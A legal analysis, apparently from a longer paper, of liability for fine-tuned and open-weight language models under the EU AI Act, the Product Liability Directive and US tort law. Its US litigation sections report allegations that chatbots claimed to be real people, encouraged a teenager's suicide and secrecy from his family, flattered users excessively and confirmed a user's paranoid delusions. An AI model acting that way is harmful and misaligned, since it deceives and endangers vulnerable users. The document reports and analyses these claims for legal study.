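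For a typical large language model, the guidelines estimate compute with the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (mostly weights) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. If a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens, that takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.67 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the model at the threshold for systemic risk. A third of that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The modifier trains a model of the same size, so P cancels out, and the modifier exceeds the one-third threshold if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did, or about 5.6 trillion in this example.

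| Modification | Tokens | Compute in FLOP | Share of original | Chip-hours | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tune on 10,000 short examples | 10 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00006% | 3.4 | No |
| A billion tokens of medical text, used three times | 3 billion | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 0.018% | 1,000 | No |
| Very large retraining | 5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 1.7 million | No |
| Slightly larger retraining | 6 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 36% | 2 million | Yes |

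The chip-hours follow the guidelines' assumptions that Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half that speed. The last modification would occupy 1,000 of these chips for 84 days. The light fine-tune, which is about what the firm in the dosage example might do, would have to be more than 550,000 times larger to reach the threshold.

The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently qualify and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. The number could grow as developers use more compute in the later stages of training. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, mention that these stages may have accounted for 40 percent of all the compute behind OpenAI's o1 model. A company that used the same proportion to modify someone else's base model would use two thirds of the original compute, well above the threshold.

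A modifier that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. This is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it does not. If the original took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just short of systemic risk, a modifier that knows this can use up to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP without becoming a provider. One that does not know and cannot estimate it becomes a provider at about a ninetieth of that amount, or about 56 billion tokens for a model of 100 billion parameters. A customer can therefore become a provider because the developer did not disclose its compute. This is less likely with open-weight models, because anyone can count the parameters and then needs only the number of training tokens to estimate the compute.

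The guidelines do not make clear whether several smaller modifications add up. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's note, by Orrick, advises modifiers to keep a running total. The guidelines also leave a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. According to Hacker and Holweg, the Commission's consultation draft would have covered a modifier that pushed the combined compute past 10²⁵ FLOP, but the final rules on modifiers contain no such provision. For example, if one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total exceeds 10²⁵, but the second company has added only 22 percent of the original compute.

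A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the duties in Article 55.

A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API may not count as its modifier. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model, and the developer keeps that control when it hosts the fine-tuned version.

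### Who answers for smaller changes

Most fine-tuning falls far below the threshold, and the guidelines do not settle who is then responsible for the altered model. Orrick infers that the original provider is, even though it did not make the change. In a passage that supports this inference, the Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change a model's systemic risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones.

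Another passage supports the opposite reading. Later development is part of the original model's lifecycle if the provider does it or has someone do it on its behalf, and the guidelines treat changes by anyone else separately. Modifiers also have no duty under the Act to tell the original provider what they have done, and a developer that has published its weights cannot document changes it doesn't know about. The better reading is probably that the developer must consider in advance what fine-tuning could do to its model, and that nobody has to document the small changes outsiders make.

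Orrick sees an exception under which modifiers become providers if they market the altered model under their own name. Hacker and Holweg would apply this even to a company that does not change the model. In their example, a firm called Prompt Company becomes a provider if it names a model "PromptCompany-GPT", but not if it chooses a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT". They base this on an analogy with the Act's rule for high-risk systems. Their view is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, under which a modifier becomes a provider only through a significant change.

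Contracts can fill part of the gap. Orrick suggests that providers require their customers to report modifications, permit audits and reimburse any resulting fines. This can work for a hosted model, whose developer has a contract with every customer. A developer that added such terms to an open licence could lose its open-source relief, and often would not know whom to enforce them against.

### Counting added risk as well as compute

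Hacker and Holweg warn that under a pure compute test, an organisation could fine-tune a systemic-risk model on hate speech with little compute, and neither it nor the original developer would have to test the much riskier chatbot that resulted. They propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding a review of the modification's likely consequences. The modifier would list the ways the altered model could fail and assess how severe, likely and easy to detect each failure is. If the modification added a major risk, the modifier would become a provider, however little compute it had used. Article 55 would apply only if the added risk was systemic.

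Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally pass this review, but fine-tuning on news reports about criminal suspects would fail it because the model might start accusing innocent people of crimes. Someone who altered the weights to remove safeguards would also typically become a provider. The review covers changes made without training too, such as connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's files. But if a maintenance assistant injured a worker because it consulted an outdated manual, its builder would not become the provider of a new model. Hacker and Holweg leave that case to tort law and the rules for high-risk systems, since the fault lies in the choice of documents.

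This proposal tracks the danger better than the compute test does, because even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. But it is less predictable, since two firms could review the same modification and reach different conclusions. A modifier also has an incentive to find no major risk, and a review on paper may miss the unexpected effects that make small fine-tunes dangerous. Testing the model before and after each change would catch more of these effects, but Hacker and Holweg consider compulsory testing too burdensome for many small firms.

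Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, objects that existing liability rules treat fine-tuning as ordinary use. Zhang calls fine-tuning "capability reconfiguration" because it changes a model's behaviour, its risks and the settings it suits, whereas ordinary use only draws on abilities the model already has. Zhang therefore argues that whoever controls those capabilities should be responsible for them. The modifier would owe a duty of care throughout fine-tuning and answer for new capabilities it should have foreseen, whether or not it did. Zhang also proposes separate liability for training data and a duty to disclose risks and keep records.

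In the dosage example, these rules would make the firm responsible for wrong doses in its training data, and the patient would have records to rely on. Zhang sees the AI Act's rules on substantial modification as a step in this direction. The one-third test fits the theory poorly because it measures the computing power used to make a change, not the change's effect. Zhang's concept also has a weakness, because all fine-tuning reconfigures a model to some extent and a court would still need to decide how much reconfiguration is enough.

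### New providers and new manufacturers

Hacker and Holweg also argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should automatically count as a new manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, if the directive's other conditions are met. They reason that the AI Act takes precedence over the General Product Safety Regulation because it is the more specific safety law for AI, so its definition should supply the safety-law threshold that applies first under the directive.

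Article 3(23) of the Act defines substantial modification for AI systems, not models. The definition refers to a conformity assessment, which general-purpose models do not undergo, and Hacker and Holweg apply it to models only by analogy. The one-third figure is an even weaker basis for a liability rule, because it comes from non-binding guidelines that exclude liability law. A court will more likely use the directive's test of foreseeability and added hazard. A modification can then be substantial under one law but not the other.

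| Modification of published weights, sold commercially | Provider by compute alone | Provider with the added risk review | Manufacturer through substantial modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tune on accurate machinery manuals | No | No | Probably not |
| Light fine-tune that introduces wrong medicine doses | No | Probably | Likely, unless the developer foresaw medical fine-tuning |
| Light fine-tune that removes safeguards | No | Yes | Likely, unless the developer foresaw it |
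| Training on 6 trillion tokens that adds languages but no new hazard | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

If compute is the only test, a modifier can be a provider under the AI Act without being a manufacturer under the directive, or the reverse. Adding the risk review brings the two laws closer, but the review does not cover what the original developer foresaw. Hacker and Holweg themselves accept that a modifier can be a manufacturer without being a provider. If a court adopted the one-third figure, a firm that made a model dangerous with a few hours of training would escape the directive's rule on modifications. The patient could still sue the firm as the maker of a component or of its own product.

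### What a breach means for an injured person

The AI Act imposes regulatory duties and fines. It gives injured people no general right to damages, and they do not receive the fines. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, but a complaint can only prompt the authorities to act.

A breach can still support a civil claim. Under the Product Liability Directive, breaching a mandatory safety requirement creates a presumption that the product is defective, and the duty in Article 55 to reduce risks might count as such a requirement. A missing copyright policy, however, would not help an injured patient's claim.

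National law offers another route to compensation. Under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, someone who breaks a law that protects individuals must compensate a person harmed by the breach. Dutch and Austrian law have similar rules. In *QB v Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), the Court of Justice held that EU rules on approving vehicles protect individual car buyers as well as the public. Hacker and Holweg conclude that the AI Act "clearly qualifies" as a protective law because it aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

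A court would have to examine the particular duty, so that conclusion is too broad. The Mercedes judgment relied partly on the certificate of conformity that a manufacturer supplies for the buyer of each car. The closest equivalent in the AI Act is the information that a provider gives to companies building on its model, which would help the pharmacy app's owner more than the patient. Article 55 is about risks to society as a whole, so the developer would argue that it does not protect any particular person.

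In an ordinary negligence case, a court may use the Act's duties as evidence of what a careful company does. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to do so and stress that modifiers owe a duty of care whether or not they are providers. They compare language models to Google's autocomplete. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that Google had to act once it learned that autocomplete was suggesting defamatory search terms. Only a developer that hosts its model could fully comply with such a duty.

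The Act also affects what evidence exists. In the dosage example, a court could order the developer to disclose the technical documentation that the Act requires, but a developer that qualifies for the Act's open-source relief may never have written any. The firm that fine-tuned the published model used too little compute to become a provider under the guidelines, so the patient could not accuse it of breaching the Act's duties for model providers.

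In the misuse example, the stranger is not a provider either, because using an altered model privately does not place it on the market. The worker could argue that the original developer breached Article 55 by failing to consider how easily someone could remove the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. This argument is available only if the model has systemic risk. The worker would also have to show that a proper assessment would have prevented the attack, for example because the developer would have withheld the weights.

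## Garcia v. Character Technologies and other US suits over hosted chatbots

American law has no counterpart to the EU's product liability directive. Under state tort law, a strict product liability claim fails at the outset if the judge decides that software is not a product. Most chatbot suits so far concern chatbots that the defendant hosts.

### What Garcia alleged

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. The company runs Character A.I., an app whose chatbots play fictional people, celebrities and professionals. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss (*Order*, 2025). At this stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so the facts below are Garcia's version.

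Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and within a couple of months he was addicted. Some of the conversations were sexual, and in others a character professed to love him. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. Sewell exchanged his last messages with a character moments before his death.

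Garcia objected to the app's design as well as to what the chatbots wrote. The characters stuttered, appeared to type, and often insisted that they were real people. The app did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both founders had worked on an earlier language model, LaMDA. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. The court dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury tested the allegations and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

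### Why the court treated the app as a product

Florida follows section 402A of the *Restatement (Second)*, which does not define "product" and gives only tangible examples, such as a car and a water heater. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Courts have also long refused to treat ideas and words as products. In one case, a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and her product liability claim failed because the harm came from the ideas in the game.

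Rulings on apps and platforms conflict, as the decisions that the Florida court discussed show.

| Case | Software | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Brookes v. Lyft* (Florida state court, 2022) | Lyft's app, which allegedly distracted a driver | A product |
| *Jacobs v. Meta* (California state court, 2023) | Facebook | More like a service, though its recommendation algorithms might be products |
| Social media addiction litigation (federal court in California, 2023) | Several social media platforms | Some functions are similar enough to tangible products |
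| *T.V. v. Grindr* (federal court in Florida, 2024) | Grindr's dating app | A recommendation to allow the product claim, but the case ended before the judge adopted it |

The *Garcia* court followed the Lyft case in separating an app from the ideas it conveys. It treated the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content, and the missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, the human mannerisms and the missing filter as design choices. The court reasoned that the conversations may have harmed Sewell, but that the design defects had made them possible. It therefore treated Character A.I. as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app.

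This distinction is easier to apply to a social network, where users write the posts and the company designs the system that displays them. A chatbot's developer shapes both its manner and its content through the same training, so claimants can describe almost any harmful answer as a missing filter, and defendants can describe almost any design choice as expression. A stutter, for example, is a design choice under the ruling, but it reaches the user as text.

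The distinction also affects who is liable when one company supplies the model and another builds the app. Age checks and reporting tools are part of the app, regardless of who trained the model. Of the design defects the court listed, only the human mannerisms could plausibly come from the model's weights.

Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* finds that courts increasingly allow product liability claims against social media platforms, ride-hailing apps and chatbots. Those rulings do not bind courts in other states, which is one reason some legislators want to declare AI a product by statute.

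### The free-speech defence

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the chatbot's speech. The court agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. It compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a sales ban on behalf of young male customers.

But the defendants still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and the court found that they had mostly offered analogies to video games and social media. The Supreme Court protects video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. The defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" do the same. The court also drew on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which she questioned whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform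 leaves the choice to an AI tool.

The court said only that it was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage, so the defendants could have raised the defence again later. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the analysis cursory and points out that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The criticism has some force, because the court recognised listeners' rights but then decided the point by asking about the speaker. Even if a higher court held that chatbot output was protected speech, claimants could still argue that a missing age check has nothing to do with speech.

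### Google as the supplier of the model

Google refused to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Shazeer and De Freitas left that November and launched Character A.I. about a year later. Google began supplying their company with cloud computing in 2023. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal that gave it a licence to the company's model and brought both founders back.

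Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Under the Florida rule the court applied, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective.

The court rejected Garcia's argument to the extent she meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made publicly available. That would not make Google a component supplier. The court cited *Levine v. Wyeth*, which rejected a patient's argument that brand-name drug companies had supplied a part to a generic manufacturer because the manufacturer had copied their label.

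Garcia's claim survived because she alleged that Google was much more involved. She alleged that the model was first built at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. The court contrasted this with a case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. That collaboration was not enough to count as substantial participation in integrating the seats.

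Garcia could also pursue Google for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance. Google allegedly knew from internal research into the dangers of its models. Its assistance was substantial because it had tailored its services to Character Technologies. In a Supreme Court case about terrorist content, by contrast, Twitter had offered terrorists the same service as everyone else. The law professor Eric Goldman objects, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that the court could not consider at this stage anything Google had done to correct the problems after 2021.

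A developer that publishes a model and has no contact with the companies that use it is in a much better position than Google was. It has not participated in integrating the model, it offers everyone the same file, and it may not know that a particular app exists. The reasoning also discourages developers from sending engineers to help a customer build a safer app, because doing so makes them easier to sue than if they offered no help.

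The passage on publicly available technology may not protect developers who publish weights. Google had refused to release LaMDA, so the public technology was presumably research about the model. A company that builds on published weights runs the developer's own file inside its product, which is closer to installing a part than to copying a label. A claimant who can show that the weights themselves were defective also doesn't need to prove that the developer participated in the integration, although a free release raises further questions under the general law on component suppliers.

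### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. According to the family's *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. The Raines allege that it gave him information about suicide methods and urged him to hide his intentions from his family.

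The plaintiffs blame features of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time: a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, excessive agreement with the user, and a tendency to prolong conversations. They also point to two changes in OpenAI's instructions for its models. ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o launched, OpenAI told it to give users space to feel heard and not to end the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and asked for "extra care" instead. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

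OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death. It argued that Adam had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI also blamed misuse (IBTimes UK, *Adam Raine*) and relied on its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm (PC Gamer, *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*).

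The misuse argument looks weak, since a company that writes a rule against a use has evidently foreseen it. Adam's earlier illness is relevant to causation, but a defendant's conduct can be a legal cause without being the only one. The referrals to help are OpenAI's best evidence because they suggest that the safeguards worked and that Adam disregarded them. The Raines can reply that the conversations continued despite the referrals.

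No trial is close. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated *Raine* with eleven other cases, over the Raines' opposition and with OpenAI's support. The order paused all twelve cases, including any further challenges to the complaints, until a judge took over the group. That judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

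### Later suits and verdicts

Several newer suits concern victims who were not using the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate's executor sued in state court, and a second suit followed in federal court. OpenAI failed to stop the federal suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

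In another federal case, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The free-speech defence has come up in this case too, and the widow has asked the court to reject it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

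Other claimants say that chatbots' medical advice harmed them. A Florida pastor who sued OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT's answers led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and that eight state attorneys general sued on 14 October. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Whether ChatGPT is a product matters less to these claims, because a company can mislead customers about a service just as easily.

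Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that juries in New Mexico and California ruled against social media companies in March 2026 over harm to minors. Meta then settled with the states in August. These outcomes will encourage people suing chatbot companies, but they don't determine how courts will treat text that a company's own model generates.

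### What hosting adds to a claim

A hosting company's records can show what the model told the user and what the company could have noticed. According to the Raines' complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reports that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. Only the host has these confidence scores, though a user's device might hold a copy of the conversation.

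The same records can help the defence. OpenAI found in Adam's chat history that ChatGPT had referred him to help, and it argues that the full history shows ChatGPT was not at fault.

An automated flag doesn't necessarily prove that anyone at the company knew of the danger. The *Garcia* court noted that a bank does not have actual knowledge of fraud merely because it disregarded red flags on an account. An automated flag that no employee has read seems similar, so it would be weak evidence for an aiding and abetting claim. It is much more useful in a negligence claim, where the claimant needs to show only what a careful company would have foreseen.

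Whether a host must monitor its users at all is less certain. American law generally imposes no duty to protect people from themselves or from third parties. A duty to prevent suicide usually rests on physical custody, and Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of her son. The court found a duty anyway, because Florida law requires anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others to take precautions if they are in a position to control the risk. A host can meet that condition while it runs the model.

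Newer complaints rely on other grounds for a duty. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for negligent undertaking, the rule that someone who volunteers to protect others must do so with reasonable care. If scanning conversations for danger counts as volunteering, a company could, perversely, reduce its exposure by scanning less. Monitoring also has practical limits. According to the petition to coordinate the California cases, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If the system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand each week, staff would have to review more than 700,000 false alarms.

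Updates to a chatbot give claimants evidence about its design. The Raines can point to ChatGPT's earlier refusals as a safer design that OpenAI had used and then abandoned. OpenAI could respond that a flat refusal may leave a person in crisis without help, and a jury would have to weigh the two arguments. An update also weakens any defence that the model was safe when it launched.

A host can also cut off a dangerous user, and a court can order it to. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, fearing that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. The judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) accuses OpenAI of negligent entrustment,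 which means giving something dangerous to a person the owner has reason to think will misuse it. The claim suits a hosted model because the company can reconsider a user's access at any time. Someone who publishes weights decides once, for everyone, and usually knows nothing about the people who download them.

### The hosted examples under American law

The closest real case to the dosage example began in October 2026, when Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI. They allege that she reduced her daily dose of an epilepsy drug from 400 milligrams to zero before her death (EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026)), and that ChatGPT designed the schedule for the reduction (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). OpenAI made both the model and the chatbot, whereas three companies share the work in the dosage example.

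The patient can most easily sue the company behind the pharmacy app. The company will argue that a wrong dose is information, not a product. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), where readers fell seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. But that court also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to yield the result it was designed for, and a dosing app fits that description better than a general chatbot. Under *Garcia*, the patient should complain that the app had no upper limit on doses and no pharmacist's check, because these are design choices.

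The developer supplied a component, so if the original model made the same mistake, the patient can argue that the component was defective. If the error came from the firm's training data, the patient has to show that the developer substantially participated in building the fine-tuned model into the app. The developer ran the training on its own computers, but it did so through a self-service tool that works the same way for every customer. That is much less involvement than the tailored support that Google allegedly gave Character Technologies. The patient would have a stronger case if the developer's engineers had helped to choose the data or test the doses.

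Negligence may be the better claim against the developer, which could have barred medical dosing or tested for it. If the developer kept the firm's training data and the patient's request, those records should show where the wrong dose came from. They could just as easily clear the developer as show that it was at fault.

Like the victims in the Soelberg and Florida State cases, the injured worker in the misuse example never used the model. That alone does not defeat a product claim in Florida, where strict liability extends to foreseeable bystanders. The worker's complaint also fits the *Garcia* distinction better than the patient's does, because a fine-tuning service that lets a customer remove safeguards has a design problem regardless of what the model later writes.

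The developer would answer, as OpenAI has in the Florida State case, that it could not have known what the stranger planned. If the developer's records show that its systems flagged the account and nobody acted, the worker has a good argument that the attack was foreseeable and that the developer could have prevented it by closing the account. A human reviewer's mistake could be just as damaging to the developer's defense. Edelson PC (2026) describes a reviewer who restored a user's account after an alert about weapons. If nothing triggered a flag, the worker would need expert evidence that reasonable checks would have caught the training data or the attack plans.

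The worker must also prove that the stranger's crime did not break the chain of causation. Courts are more willing to hold a defendant responsible for a crime by someone else if it was the risk that made the defendant's conduct careless. Even then, state law determines whether the developer must also cover the stranger's share of the damages.

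## US tort law when weights are free to download

US courts have not settled whether an American developer is liable for an injury caused by weights it gave away. The suits over general-purpose models that Ramakrishnan lists are against Character Technologies, OpenAI and xAI, and he cites no ruling on published weights. Until a court decides such a case, the best guide is how courts have treated guns, valves, meat grinders and other products that people misuse or alter after they leave the maker's control.

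### When a free download counts as commercial

Product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. Even a court that treats software as a product, as the *Garcia* court did with a chatbot app, must therefore decide whether posting a file for free is a commercial distribution. Under section 20(b) of the *Restatement (Third)* on product liability, a business is a commercial distributor if it gives products away to promote their use or some other commercial activity. For example, a company that mails free shampoo samples to homes is liable if the shampoo burns someone's scalp.

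Ramakrishnan applies this rule to a developer that publishes a model without properly testing whether it encourages self-harm. A teenager downloads the model, talks to it and hurts himself. If the developer published the weights for commercial advantage, Ramakrishnan considers it arguable, though not entirely clear, that product liability applies. One such advantage comes from "commoditizing the complement", which means making one product free to increase demand for another that is used with it. For example, a company that rents out computing power gains customers when good models are free. If the developer had no commercial motive, the release is almost certainly not a commercial distribution, and the teenager has no product claim.

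A claimant would therefore look for evidence of the developer's motive in its internal documents, prices for hosted access and public statements. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, describes how Meta promoted its Llama models as good for innovation and security and compatible with profit, and a claimant would quote statements like these. A university laboratory that publishes a model for other researchers is probably safe from a product claim. A start-up that gives away its first model to impress investors is harder to classify. Section 20(b) covers roughly the same releases as the EU directive, except that it has no exclusion for open-source licences.

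Courts could extend product liability to non-commercial releases, but Ramakrishnan warns against it with an example. A developer with no commercial motive publishes a defective model, which gives the locations of nearby tall buildings even to users who show clear signs of being suicidal. A hobbyist downloads the model, builds it into an app and puts it online for anyone to use. Product liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution. If the developer's lack of commercial motive is no defence, the hobbyist's isn't either, and he is liable for a defect he did not create.

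Courts could make an exception to strict liability for a hobbyist who distributes a model. They usually hold distributors liable on the grounds that a distributor can press the manufacturer for safer products, can spread the cost of injuries, and may be the only party the victim can reach. A hobbyist can do neither of the first two, and the third reason applies only if the victim cannot reach the developer. But Ramakrishnan thinks each such exception would make the law less predictable, and he prefers to use negligence, which does not require commercial distribution.

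### Why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence

Section 7 of the *Restatement (Third)* on physical and emotional harm sets out a general duty to take reasonable care. The duty does not depend on price or motive, so it applies to a university as much as to Meta. It also covers harm from weights stolen because the developer guarded them badly, or from a model that the developer used only internally. Product liability covers neither case, because the developer did not distribute the model.

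Ramakrishnan's other objection is that California's standard jury instruction on design defects is a poor fit for model weights. Under that instruction, jurors weigh the cost and feasibility of a safer alternative design. But developers produce weights through training, an automated process of trial and error, rather than designing them as engineers design a ladder. If the complaint is that the developer tested too little before publishing, a question about alternative designs will confuse the jury. The negligence instruction fits that complaint much better, because under it jurors consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

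Negligence puts claimants at a disadvantage because they must prove that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction itself when a model does something plainly unacceptable, such as encouraging suicide. He is also open to a narrow form of strict product liability for such cases. Inferring carelessness from a malfunction works well for a hosted model but less well for published weights, because someone else may have fine-tuned the model before it malfunctioned, and that person's carelessness may be the cause instead of the developer's.

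Courts also limit negligence claims for purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan wants them to relax those limits when a model does something that would be a crime or a serious wrong if a person did it. The patient and the worker in the two examples suffered bodily injuries, so they do not need this change.

### Care before release

A developer that publishes weights must take nearly all of its precautions before release, whereas a host can correct its mistakes later. The developer may not know what to look for at that stage. Ramakrishnan points out that a little fine-tuning or extra software can make a model much better at a task, and that people may discover the most effective methods only after release. A careful developer would therefore test its model with the safeguards removed, as an attacker would use it. It might also give the weights to trusted researchers first, or keep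 the model behind an API for a while.

Nobel and colleagues expect developers to argue that they cannot be at fault for failing to do the impossible, since nobody knows how to build safeguards that a person holding the weights cannot remove. An earlier draft of their article, *Unbundling AI Openness*, contains the possible answer that a court could find the decision to publish unreasonable in itself, particularly if the developer knew that it could neither control misuse nor reverse the release. This answer is sound as far as it goes, because a developer that cannot make a dangerous model safe can still keep the weights private.

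The benefits of publishing a model also count in deciding whether publishing it was reasonable. A published model helps hospitals and researchers, and it lets defenders look for weaknesses in their own systems. Ramakrishnan can imagine a time when many models are capable of serious cyberattacks and publishing another one helps defenders more than attackers. A release that would be careless one year could therefore be reasonable two years later.

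Some courts may never reach that comparison, because a judge can rule on policy grounds that a whole class of defendants owes no duty. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences. Developers will say that a general model is like a car, an ordinary product that some buyers will misuse. Claimants will cite *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's Supreme Court held that whoever keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. The anthrax analogy suits a model with a rare and specific ability to do great harm, but not one that writes emails quickly, even though a criminal could use those emails to spread malware.

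### When someone else's act breaks the chain

A developer does not automatically escape liability because a stranger used its model to commit a crime. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a defendant can still be liable for harm from a crime if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a hotel that leaves its guests' keys on an unattended counter can be liable if a burglar uses them. A developer is in a similar position if it publishes a model despite evidence that the model is unusually good at breaking into industrial systems, and someone uses it to do that. If someone instead uses the model to run a romance scam, the developer has a much better argument that the crime was unrelated to what made the release negligent.

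In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer gives a university a copy of its weights under a commercial agreement. The university negligently fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan would hold the university liable, and the developer only if it had reason to suspect that the university would be careless.

That reasoning is harder to apply when anybody can download the model. The developer has no reason to suspect any particular person, but it can be sure that some of a million downloaders will be careless. Courts do not normally treat foreseeable carelessness by others as breaking the chain of causation. Yet if near certainty that somebody will make a mistake were enough for liability, developers would be liable for every bad fine-tune of their models. A more workable test is whether the developer made this kind of error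 more likely, for instance by recommending the model for medical work it had never tested, or by failing to disclose a known weakness.

Some people in the industry would exempt developers from liability altogether. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has argued that only specific applications of a technology should create liability, not the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should never be liable for misuse or modification "doctrinally and normatively indefensible", though he leaves open how far their liability should extend. The essay *Responsibility follows control* takes a middle position, in which those who controlled the relevant choices share responsibility for the harm. On that view, a developer is responsible for how it trained, tested and released the model, and the company that builds on the model is responsible for the data and tools it connects and for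 whether a person checks the results.

### Proving that the careless part did the damage

A claimant must also show that the careless aspect of the developer's conduct caused the injury. If a developer skipped a safety test, for example, the claimant must prove that the test would have found the problem and that the developer would then have withheld or changed the model. The law professor Gabriel Weil regards this as a serious obstacle, because nobody can trace a single answer back through billions of weights to a missing test.

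Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when a defendant was clearly at fault. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. Courts also often presume that people would have heeded a warning they never received.

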